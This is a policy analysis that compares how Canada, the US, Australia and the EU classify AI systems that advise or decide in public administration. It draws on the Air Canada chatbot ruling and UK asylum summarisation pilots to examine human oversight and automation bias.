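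The treatment of unknown answers is harder to defend. The Government of Canada tells departments that don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it treats an unknown risk as a low one. A department that hasn't checked whether its model disadvantages some applicants could get a lower score than one that has checked and found that it does. The rule does less damage early in a project, when many answers are still unknown and departments must complete the questionnaire again before launch, but it isn't limited to that first round.

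A published assessment shows how the results look in practice. It concerns a machine-learning system for managing work on Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give it a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and a current score of 30. Because the raw and current scores are equal, the department received no deduction. The system came out at level I. (It predates the longer questionnaire introduced in 2025, so its 30 points can't be read as a share of today's 169.)

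Under Level I, the department did not have to tell clients that software was involved. As one safeguard, the assessment says officers will recalculate a claim if the client asks about the file. That helps people who suspect a mistake, but those who don't know that software handled their claim have less reason to ask.

### What each level requires

The table summarises the main requirements in the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

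| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | A person decides | A person decides |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus published details of the system | Notice, plus published details of the system |
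| Explanation | General explanation, published | Individual explanation of a refusal or regulatory action | As for level II | As for level II |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with checks on completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

The Treasury Board is a committee of ministers, so a level IV system needs political approval as well as technical review. A department can also satisfy the peer-review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

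Before the 2025 amendments, the Government of Canada consulted on a draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The draft kept the requirement for a human decision at levels III and IV. It proposed notifying clients at level I as well, and having a senior official approve systems at levels I and II. At the upper levels, people would also have to review the software's decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness". This is more demanding than the 2023 text, which requires human "intervention points" and a human final decision but doesn't specify what the person should check. According to the government's description of the current questionnaire, human involvement and peer review still increase with the level.

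### Low-level deciders and high-level advisers

The directive describes each level by the decision's effects and how long they last. At level I, effects are small and often reversible and brief. At level II, they are moderate, likely reversible and short-term. At level III, they are high and can be difficult to reverse, and at level IV they are very high and often permanent. These descriptions don't include the software's role.

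As a result, a system that decides alone can rank below one that only advises, the reverse of their order in the three-tier scheme. Suppose a department lets software decide whether small groups may hold picnics in a national park. A wrongly refused group can apply again or go elsewhere, so the software might well sit at level I and issue its decisions with no officer involved. By contrast, an immigration officer might use a model that only recommends whether to admit people who say they are fleeing persecution. A wrong refusal could lead to someone's death, so the model could reach level III or IV.

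The score follows these descriptions only loosely because it also measures other things. The impact area accounts for 52 of the 169 points, or 31%, and the data area for slightly more. A system with the maximum impact score and no other points would reach only level II, where software may decide alone. In practice, a system with such serious effects would almost certainly score points in other areas, but it would need at least 35 there to reach level III. Two systems that can do equal harm may therefore get different levels because one uses more sensitive data. A department that wants to know how serious a system's effects could be should look at the impact score separately.

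The requirement for a human decision also changes little for systems that only advise. If the disability-benefit tool stays at level III, an officer makes the final decision, as the department had planned. The officer might still refuse the claim after reading a summary that omits a medical report. At this level, the peer review and the individual explanation could do more to reveal the error. An applicant who learns the reasons for a refusal may notice that they don't mention the report.

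For agents, the separate guidance can be stricter than the directive. The directive lets a level II system make decisions without anyone's direct involvement when the effects are moderate and likely to be reversible. If the system is an agent, the guidance recommends that a person confirm each action that changes a record. The only exception is for effects that are demonstrably low and trivial to undo, which excludes moderate effects that are only likely to be reversible.

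### Checking the departments' answers

Departments assess their own systems and publish the results, but publication doesn't show that the answers are correct. The 2023 text requires no peer review at level I, so a department that understates a risk and gets its system placed at that level also avoids review by an expert who might have noticed the error. The 2024 draft would have reviewers examine the questionnaire as well as the system, but only from level II upwards.

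Peer review also has a weakness, because the department chooses the reviewer. The directive allows a contracted vendor to do the review, but the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* lists payment for the review as a possible conflict of interest. Reviewers must disclose such conflicts, and the department decides how to handle them. This makes the reviewer less independent than the term "peer review" suggests, although paying an expert isn't improper and few would do the work for free.

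Measuring compliance would require comparing the published assessments with a list of the systems in use. In November 2025, the government published an early version of a register of its AI systems, which had to draw on access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions as well as the assessments. A system can be in the register without an assessment and not breach the directive, which covers only some uses of AI. To find breaches, someone would have to establish which decisions each system contributes to, and how. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of what the register reveals and omits, argues that how well impact assessments work depends on institutional incentives and on how organisations carry them out. The scoring rules give departments an incentive to report less risk and more mitigation, because doing so reduces their obligations.

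Scores are also hard to compare over time. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, reports that the Treasury Board team calls the questionnaire a work in progress and has changed its scoring. The 2025 revision added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts. A rise in the average score could therefore mean that departments are automating riskier decisions, or only that the form now covers more risks.

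Under the 2024 draft, departments would also send the Secretariat a summary of how each system meets the directive before the system is launched, and the Secretariat would publish an annual overview. The Government of Canada describes the amendments it adopted in 2025 in more general terms, saying they increase transparency, make senior officials more accountable and improve testing and monitoring.

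The draft proposes that departments record every time a person overrides the software and use the records to find problems. This comes close to measuring whether oversight works, but overrides show only the errors that officers caught, not those they missed. If officers correctly override 1% of recommendations, the software may be wrong 1% of the time, with officers catching every error, or wrong 5% of the time, with officers catching a fifth of the errors. The guidance on agents includes a check that could distinguish these cases by having human experts occasionally do the agent's task by hand and compare the results.

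## Legal tests for when AI advice counts as a decision

Canada's directive applies even when software only gives an official a summary or a score, so departments there rarely have to argue about whether advice amounts to a decision. In the United States and the European Union, by contrast, the responsible organisation has to test an AI system, document it and arrange oversight if the system's output influences a decision strongly enough. Otherwise, few duties apply beyond the ordinary ones on privacy and security.

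An invented example shows where different rules separate advice from a decision. A benefits agency receives 10,000 applications for housing support a year. A language model writes a one-page summary of each application and flags any that seem doubtful, and a caseworker makes every decision. In the three-tier scheme, the summaries are informational and the flags are decision support.

The flags can harm applicants before the caseworker decides anything, and a legal test applied only to the final decision would miss that harm. Suppose the model flags 800 applications, the agency takes an extra six weeks to investigate each one, and 600 turn out to be sound. If caseworkers clear all 600, every final decision is correct and the catch rate for wrong flags is 100%, but 600 households have still waited an extra six weeks for help with the rent.

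### A principal basis in the United States

US federal agencies follow M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. OMB calls AI "high-impact" when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including civil rights, health and access to government services. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the phrase "principal basis" already appeared in a 2024 memo from the Biden administration.

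The definition combines role and stakes, but high stakes can't make up for a modest role, as they can on IMDRF's medical grid. The extra duties don't apply to a tool that only contributes to a decision, however much harm the decision could do. A decision can have more than one principal basis, though, so the benefits agency couldn't take its model out of the definition just by showing that caseworkers also look at bank statements.

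OMB lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. One covers applying for federal benefits, deciding on applications and detecting attempted fraud, so the benefits assistant fits it in more than one way. Others include diagnosing patients, assessing the risk that a suspect poses, and screening job applicants. The memo doesn't cover software that follows only rules written by people. It would therefore exclude a hand-written rule that flagged everyone who had moved house twice in a year, even though that rule could delay the same households.

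The presumption is limited because the categories cover only AI that serves as a principal basis. If an official concludes that a use in one of them doesn't meet the definition, the official documents the reasons and notifies the agency's chief AI officer. Opting out is fairly easy because OMB doesn't require the officer's approval first, though the officer can reopen the question at any time. The agency must show the determination to OMB on request and publish a summary of each one with its justification, which outsiders can challenge.

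OMB sets minimum practices for uses that remain high-impact. The agency must test the system before launch in conditions that reflect real use, and monitor it afterwards. It must train the staff who operate the system and provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. It must also complete an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, data, costs and possible effects on rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named person signs to accept the risk. People affected by a decision get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, and users and the public can comment on the system.

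These practices work better for the summaries than for the flags. If a caseworker refuses an applicant after reading a bad summary, the applicant can appeal, and OMB lets agencies use an existing appeals process for this. If a flag delays a household's payment by six weeks, the household has no refusal to appeal. The agency would discover the delay only if it monitored how many flags were wrong and how long each one held up a payment.

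Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they follow the practices, and they must stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply. A chief AI officer can waive a practice after finding in writing that it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting it and recertify it every year. Pilots are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them, though agencies must still apply the practices where practicable. A pilot of the benefits assistant in one city could therefore delay real payments without all the safeguards in place.

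### What counts as independent review

OMB states that AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, but it doesn't explain in detail how much a person has to do before the AI stops being a principal basis for it. The fullest official answer so far concerns hiring. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), an August 2026 memo from Scott Kupor, director of the US Office of Personnel Management, advises agencies on how to apply M-25-21 to recruitment. The memo gives that office's views, developed in consultation with OMB, and agencies still make their own determinations.

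Kupor describes the test as "functional, not formal". The agency has to identify what actually justifies the decision. If an official independently reviews the supporting material, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the AI's work, the official's judgement justifies the decision and the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for it. If officials in practice approve the output without reading the record, the use is high-impact even though a person signs every decision.

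Résumé screening, for example, is presumed high-impact. But Kupor considers it typically not high-impact if the AI extracts and summarises the applicant's documents, and an official reads the whole package and would reach the same result from the documents alone. Even software that scores and ranks candidates can be classed as not high-impact if an official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the candidate's own answers. It remains high-impact if the AI is the only scoring instrument and nobody can review how it scored candidates.

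If the same reasoning applied to benefits, two offices could use identical software and have different duties. The use would clearly be high-impact in an office where caseworkers copy the model's reasons into the file, but might not be in one where they read each application and record their own reasons. The FDA's test for medical software depends instead on what the developer enables doctors to review, not on what doctors do. Kupor's version is closer to the real risk, but an agency has to apply it before launch, when it can only guess how its staff will behave. Kupor's suggested wording for agencies addresses this by committing them to revisit the determination if an audit shows that the reviews aren't working as documented.

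A harder problem is that advice can influence a decision without supplying its justification. Suppose the model's summary describes an applicant's rental history as inconsistent. The caseworker then reads the full file, finds a two-week gap between addresses, and refuses the claim because of it. The caseworker checked the recorded reason, but might not have considered the gap important without the summary. An auditor who read only the file would conclude that the caseworker had decided independently.

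Kupor's condition that the official would reach the same result from the source documents does address this, but someone has to test it. The agency could give the same sample of flagged applications to two groups of caseworkers, hide the flags and summaries from one group, and compare refusals:

influence = refusal rate with AI output shown − refusal rate with AI output hidden

If caseworkers refuse 30% of 200 applications when they see the output and 18% when they don't, the output accounts for about 24 refusals. The difference would show that the output influences decisions, but not which group was right. Kupor asks agencies to sample outputs for accuracy, which is useful but doesn't measure influence.

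Hiring officials, like doctors who check software's advice, are short of time. Kupor opens by warning agencies that they may be compromising efficiency by not adopting AI, and cites a target of 80 days for the average hire. Staff under pressure to meet that target have a reason to skim the software's advice. If they do, a use that began outside the high-impact definition could come to meet it without any change to the software.

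Kupor's memo is stricter about flags. For checks on a candidate's file before a final job offer, it counts a delay as affecting access to employment. Staff must verify any flag that would remove a candidate from consideration, and they can't accept the absence of a flag in place of a required certification. By analogy, if the benefits agency stops payments as soon as the model flags an application, the flag looks like a principal basis for the delay, whoever makes the final decision. The agency would have a better argument that it isn't if a caseworker checked the file before stopping the payment.

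### Counting high-impact systems

The latest federal inventory, covering 2025, lists 3,611 AI use cases at 56 agencies (Government Executive, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). About half, 1,818, were deployed or in pilots (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 2026). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 445 high-impact systems, or 12% of the total. That count excludes another 110 in categories presumed to be high-impact, because agencies determined that those systems were not.

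These figures suggest that agencies opted out at least about a fifth of the systems they had recorded in presumed categories, because there were at most 555 such systems. The share could be higher, since some of the 445 may be high-impact without belonging to a presumed category. The count doesn't show whether the agencies were right to opt systems out. Some of the 110 may be minor tools used in a sensitive area, and others may depend on human reviews that are documented as thorough but aren't.

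The 12% figure is also not a reliable measure of how much federal AI affects people's rights or safety. FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, reports that agencies differ substantially in how they disclose high-impact uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* cautions that agencies report their own uses and that some offices are unsure what to include. Government Executive puts growth since 2024 at 105% and Brookings puts it at 69%, which implies that they start from different totals for 2024. Kupor's memo, which came out after the inventory, could lead agencies to label fewer hiring tools as high-impact next time.

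### Australia's wide entry test

Australia's government avoids much of this argument by making influence only one of several reasons to assess an AI use. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which sets digital policy for federal agencies, updated its policy on the responsible use of AI with effect from December 15, 2025, as DTA (2025) announced. According to DTA's *Related frameworks for AI*, a use case is in scope if any one of these applies:

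- Its use, misuse or failure could cause more than insignificant harm.
- It will "materially influence" administrative decisions that affect people, organisations or the environment.
- The public may interact with it directly, or its outputs may significantly affect the public without human review.
- It is designed to use personal, sensitive or security-classified information.
- The DTA has directed agencies to treat it as an elevated risk.

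The benefits assistant is clearly in scope. It would be in scope even without the flags because the summaries use personal data, so the agency couldn't avoid an assessment by arguing that a summary doesn't influence anyone. The personal data criterion also covers some tools that can do little harm, such as one that corrects the format of applicants' addresses. DTA excludes incidental uses that meet none of the criteria, such as grammar checkers in ordinary office software. It also exempts early experiments that don't commit the agency to anything and pose no risk of harm and no risk to privacy or security.

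DTA's *AI use case impact assessment* requires agencies to check new uses against the criteria during the design phase and, if a use is in scope, to start a full impact assessment then. They have to finish it and apply the agreed safeguards before deployment. The timing matters because during design the benefits agency could still decide to keep paying flagged applicants while it investigates them, which would remove most of the harm in the example. That change would be much more expensive once the agency had bought the software and trained its staff to stop payments.

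Agencies must begin these assessments by December 15, 2026, and must bring existing uses under the policy by April 30, 2027. They enter each in-scope use in an internal register, monitor it, and update the assessment when the use changes materially. If the inherent risk is high, a board or senior executive must govern the use, the agency must report it to the DTA, and it must be reviewed at least once a year. If the risk is medium, the agency only has to consider governance by a board or senior executive.

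Agencies also label their AI uses, choosing from the seven usage patterns in DTA's *Classification system for AI use*. One pattern, "decision-making and administrative action", covers AI used to "make, or substantially and directly inform," a decision that could affect someone's rights or interests. This includes most of the decision-support tier and part of the action-taking tier. DTA's examples include approvals, refusals, case triage, risk scoring and support for assessing benefits. Failing to act also counts, so the pattern could cover AI that flags an application and leaves it waiting in a queue.

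The patterns are less helpful for the summaries. DTA lists document summaries under "workplace productivity", which is for routine support that doesn't materially change administrative outcomes. A summary of a staff meeting fits that description, but a summary that a caseworker uses to refuse housing support may not. Fraud detection appears under "analytics", so the flags could also carry that label. Agencies may choose several patterns for one use, and the benefits agency would do best to choose decision-making for the whole assistant. But the public would still need a description of the process to know whether the software refuses claims itself or only advises the person who does.

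### The European Union's exemption for preparatory work

Under the EU's AI Act, a system's classification depends first on its area of use and then on its role. Annex III lists high-risk purposes in eight areas, including employment, policing and migration. One listed purpose is evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits. A system with a listed purpose is high-risk by default, even when a person is involved in the decision. Article 6(3) then lets the provider (the company or body that develops the system) exempt it if its role is minor enough.

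A system can qualify for exemption on any one of four grounds: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already completed, detects patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing or influencing the earlier assessment unless a person properly reviews it, or prepares for an assessment that someone else will make. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May, interprets these grounds narrowly. Preparation can include searching and indexing, or pointing a caseworker to the relevant law, but not recommending an outcome or evaluating a particular case.

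The draft contains examples very close to the benefits assistant. The table shows how these examples, and similar ones from school admissions and visa processing, apply to tools a benefits agency might use.

| What the tool does | Likely status under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sorts applications into fixed categories, such as type of benefit | Exempt |
| Finds incomplete forms so that staff can return them | Exempt |
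| Translates applications written in a foreign language | Exempt |
| Summarises medical reports that the caseworker must also review | Exempt |
| Answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular claim | High-risk |
| Flags irregularities or signs of fraud for investigation | High-risk |

Whether the model performs a procedural task therefore depends largely on what "doubtful" means. Flagging an application because a page is missing is procedural, but flagging one because the stated rent seems implausible affects who faces an investigation. The Commission counts further scrutiny and delay as effects on access to benefits, so it would recognise the harm to the 600 households even though caseworkers eventually approved their claims.

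The exemption isn't available if the model predicts from personal data how likely an applicant is to cheat. Article 6(3) excludes any system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate personal aspects such as someone's reliability, behaviour or economic situation. Drawing a conclusion about applicants' honesty is therefore profiling, though merely grouping them by age isn't necessarily.

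An agency might claim an exemption for the summaries by treating them as a separate system from the flags. The Commission allows this only if the two are genuinely separable. If their joint outputs materially influence individual decisions, it treats them as one high-risk system. The agency would have trouble defending the split if the summary mentions the model's doubts or the flag draws on the summary. The same rule applies to AI agents that divide a task among several components.

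A weakness of the exemption for summaries is that it depends on caseworkers reviewing the relevant information in the original reports. The Commission says a provider can't make a system low-risk simply by requiring human involvement, yet the required review is part of the reason for this exemption. If caseworkers stop opening the reports, the summary becomes their only source. The provider classifies the system by its intended purpose before launch and may never learn that caseworkers have stopped checking the originals. Kupor's functional test would take that change into account, at least in principle.

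The Commission and OMB disagree more sharply about translation. The Commission exempts it as an unavoidable step that doesn't decide eligibility. OMB presumes translation is high-impact when it supports an interaction that directly informs an agency's decision, although the translation would still have to be a principal basis for that decision. OMB's caution seems better founded here, because a caseworker who can't read the original has no practical way to notice that the software has turned "I was evicted" into "I moved out".

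Providers assess their own systems under Article 6(3) without needing prior approval. They must still register an exempted system in an EU database, though the 2026 amendments reduced the information required, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains. The grounds for exemption don't require a separate estimate of harm, so if the summaries count as preparatory work, they are exempt even if a bad one could lead to a family losing its home.

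### Oversight as a duty under the AI Act

Article 14 requires systems that remain high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 14 also explicitly requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when a system gives information or recommendations to a person who decides.

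The AI Act almost reverses Kupor's order of reasoning. In US hiring, a thorough human review can keep a use outside the high-impact definition. Under the AI Act, a provider must provide for human oversight because the system is high-risk, and more oversight doesn't usually change the classification. European providers therefore have less reason to exaggerate how carefully people check their systems' outputs. But Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch either. A caseworker who can reject a system's flags and understands automation bias can still accept most of the wrong ones.

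None of these duties applies yet to the benefits assistant. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027. The regulation, dated July 8, entered into force on July 27, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Rules for high-risk AI in products such as machinery and medical devices will follow on August 2, 2028.

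One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which tell providers in detail how to comply. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

### When a score becomes the decision

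European data protection law already applies, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has read it broadly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In December 2023, the court considered whether Article 22 covers a company that only calculates a score for others to use.

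The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that rates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA for information about their score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that the lenders who bought its scores made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always leads a bank to refuse a consumer loan.

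The Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's calculation of a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court was concerned that people would otherwise be unable to get an explanation of their score, since the lender can't explain it and the agency would have no duty to do so if only the lender's formal decision counted. The ruling places that duty on the agency, which has the information.

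SCHUFA's scores were decision support by the three-tier definition, because a lender still had to refuse the loan. But the court gave more weight to what lenders usually did with the score. The same calculation by a scoring company could therefore be an automated decision when a customer follows the score almost automatically, but not when a customer treats it as a minor factor.

Under the ruling, an applicant could argue that the benefits assistant's flag is the real decision if caseworkers refuse nearly everyone the model flags. The argument is less certain than in the SCHUFA case because the agency both produces and uses the flag, so it can't claim that another organisation holds the explanation. The ruling is even harder to apply to the assistant's summaries because they contain no score or verdict. The court didn't say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly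 on it. A high rate of agreement is some evidence that caseworkers draw strongly on the flags, but careful caseworkers would also agree with most flags if the flags were accurate.

Article 22 of the GDPR is stricter than the AI Act's high-risk rules. The AI Act allows high-risk systems but imposes duties on them, whereas Article 22 forbids a solely automated decision unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. A benefits agency would normally need a law. If its flags count as decisions and no law authorises them, better documentation won't make them lawful.

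### Wide and narrow tests

The table shows how the benefits assistant would probably fare under each set of rules.

| Rules | Summaries alone | Summaries with flags | Main consequence if covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Outside the definition if caseworkers really read the files | High-impact if a flag is enough to stop a payment | Minimum practices, unless waived |
| Australian policy | In scope because they use personal data | In scope, probably with a higher risk rating | Impact assessment, with more duties at high risk |
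| EU AI Act | Exempt if caseworkers review the originals | High-risk | Full set of duties from December 2027 |
| GDPR after SCHUFA | Probably not an automated decision | Possibly an automated decision | Forbidden unless an exception applies |

The case for a wide test is that advice often settles the outcome. According to the finding about bank loans in the SCHUFA case, banks refused almost everyone with a poor score, even though the credit agency itself refused nobody. OMB acknowledges that risks can arise when AI "merely informs" a decision, or when it takes no action and nobody realises that a decision was made. People can't easily complain about a flag they never see. A narrow test also gives organisations a reason to add a signature to the process, which is easy and may change nothing.

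One argument for a narrow test is that it saves staff time. Suppose an agency has 200 AI uses and a full assessment of each takes 40 hours. Assessing them all would take 8,000 hours, or more than four people working full-time for a year. If only 20 of the uses could seriously hurt anyone, nine-tenths of that time would be spent on the others. Reviewers might also become careless after reading dozens of assessments of low-risk tools, such as those that reformat addresses. Reviews also delay useful tools. If a good summariser spends six months in review, thousands of applicants could wait longer than they would have with it in use.

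Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments only delayed the problem. The missing standards lend this some support, because providers can hardly prepare efficiently for requirements whose details don't exist yet. If the burden is excessive, legislators could lighten the duties, or tie more of them to how much harm a particular system can do, instead of classifying fewer systems as high-risk.

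Australia's test covers a wide range of uses without imposing the same burden on everyone. A use is covered if it meets any of the five criteria, but the heaviest duties apply only if it is rated high risk. This seems more sensible than a single boundary between almost no duties and a great many, as long as the first check is quick and someone occasionally verifies the low ratings. With a single boundary, organisations will spend their effort arguing about which side they are on.

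The benefits agency could help its applicants more by changing what a flag triggers than by winning that argument. If it paid flagged applicants while it investigated, the 600 households with sound claims would get their rent money on time. But the other 200 might have to repay money they had already spent, so the agency would need to decide how quickly to finish its checks and how gently to recover the payments.

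## An airline chatbot and asylum summaries: informational tools whose errors mattered

Legal tests for AI advice mostly concern outputs that an organisation uses in its own decisions. But a customer can lose money by believing a company chatbot's answer, even though nobody at the company has to decide anything. Jake Moffatt, an Air Canada passenger, lost several hundred dollars this way in November 2022.

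### A refund that Air Canada did not offer

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to customers travelling because a close relative has died. When Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about these fares, the chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate if they submitted a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, because the airline didn't accept such requests after the trip.

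Moffatt paid C$794.98 for the flight out and C$845.38 for the flight back, and applied for the refund on November 17. In February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot, but Air Canada still didn't pay the refund.

No employee saw the chatbot's reply before Moffatt relied on it. Moffatt phoned the airline on the day of the first booking and learned that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. But there is no evidence that the employee mentioned when customers had to apply, and the employee had no way of knowing what the chatbot had just told Moffatt.

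Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result.

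Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

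Air Canada's better argument was that the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct rule. Rivers answered that the airline hadn't explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one against the other. The case shows a weakness in the usual safeguard for informational uses, which is that the user reads the output before relying on it. Moffatt did read the reply, but someone who doesn't know the fare rules can't spot a wrong answer just by reading it, and a link to the right answer mostly helps people who already suspect a mistake.

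Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees, 15 months after Moffatt first applied for the refund. (The tribunal seems to have shortchanged Moffatt by C$20 through two slips in addition. The two tickets add up to C$1,640.36, but the decision gives C$1,630.36. The reduced fares with taxes and charges add up to C$969.48, but the decision gives C$979.48.)

The ruling has limits as a precedent. Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision. Air Canada also relied on contract terms without giving the tribunal a copy, so a better-prepared company might have done better. Because the airline never explained what kind of chatbot it used, the case may not have involved generative AI. The type of chatbot makes little difference to the reasoning, since Rivers held the airline to the same standard for a chatbot as for an ordinary web page.

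One passenger's loss was small, but a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. Suppose 400 passengers rely on it and lose C$650 each, or C$260,000 in total. If only 20 of them pursue a claim and win, the airline pays C$13,000 and the other 380 bear the remaining C$247,000. A chatbot that could issue refunds would be in the action-taking tier, but if it applied the same wrong rule, the airline would bear the whole loss.

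### Asylum interviews in summary form

When staff use an informational tool, they might catch its mistakes before these affect anyone outside the organisation. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, relies on staff to do this in asylum cases, where wrongly refusing someone can mean returning them to a country where they face torture.

Asylum caseworkers at the UK Home Office use two AI tools. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Policy Search tool answers caseworkers' questions by finding and summarising government notes on conditions in particular countries. Both use OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. Neither tool scores a claim or recommends an outcome, so a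 simple sort would place both in the informational tier.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots that compared caseworkers who had a tool with those who didn't.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
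| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Caseworkers interviewed | 11 | 10 |

Each pilot ran in two offices that were available to take part, so the results may not hold elsewhere. Participants also reported their own data. The 23 minutes saved on interview transcripts was a 32% reduction, which implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. The search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 when the caseworker wrote the decision.

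Of the 26 caseworkers who answered the survey, 77% said a summary helped them understand a case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using the tool, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information. Critics often cite the 23% who were not fully confident in the summaries, but that is about six people, too few to say much about caseworkers in general.

### What the pilots left untested

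Technical specialists read every summary before caseworkers could use it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Those cases went ahead without a summary. This protected the claimants, but it also meant that the pilot couldn't measure how often caseworkers would have caught those errors themselves.

The Home Office could have used the rejected summaries to measure how often caseworkers notice faults. There were around 30 of these summaries, if the logged cases are a guide. Evaluators could have given them to caseworkers in a practice exercise, using claims the department had already decided, and counted how many of the faults the caseworkers noticed. Controlled experiments on over-reliance use much the same method.

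The evaluators did check the quality of a sample of decisions from both groups, and a similar proportion in each met the department's standard. None of the reasons recorded for substandard decisions related to the summaries. But the evaluation doesn't give the sample size, and the department may not measure quality reliably. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), a report by the UK's chief inspector of borders and immigration, found that 54% of decisions met the standard in the year to October 2025. The Home Office's own figure was 62%, and inspectors couldn't reconcile the two. These figures are from after the pilots, but an unreliable measure of quality could easily miss a small effect.

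The pilot was also too small to show whether the summaries changed outcomes. The evaluators found no significant difference between the two groups for the most common nationality, and said they had too few cases to test fully for other differences. Even in a comparison of all 429 logged cases, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 11 percentage points between the groups if half of all claims succeed. A tool that changed the result of one claim in 20 could therefore have gone unnoticed.

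None of the caseworkers interviewed felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because a caseworker who hasn't noticed an omission can't report being influenced by it.

### Selection and the human decision

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group, argues that the asylum tools do more than help caseworkers find information. Caseworkers must by law consider all the material facts, which come from the claimant's account and from evidence about the country they fled. The tools write new text about both and may "filter out" something crucial.

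Suppose a claimant mentions once, on page 38 of the transcript, that police recently visited their brother's house to look for them. The summary describes the claimant's earlier arrest but leaves out the visit. The caseworker accepts that the arrest happened, concludes that the police have since lost interest, and refuses the claim. Every sentence in the summary is true and a person made the decision, but the claimant may have lost because of the omission.

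In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, Alsherif and Deen (2026) argue that a human signature doesn't solve this problem, because the tools shape what the caseworker sees before deciding. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) adds that the government's country notes are themselves summaries, so the search tool produces "summaries of summaries". A detail that matters to an unusual claim could be lost in either round of summarizing.

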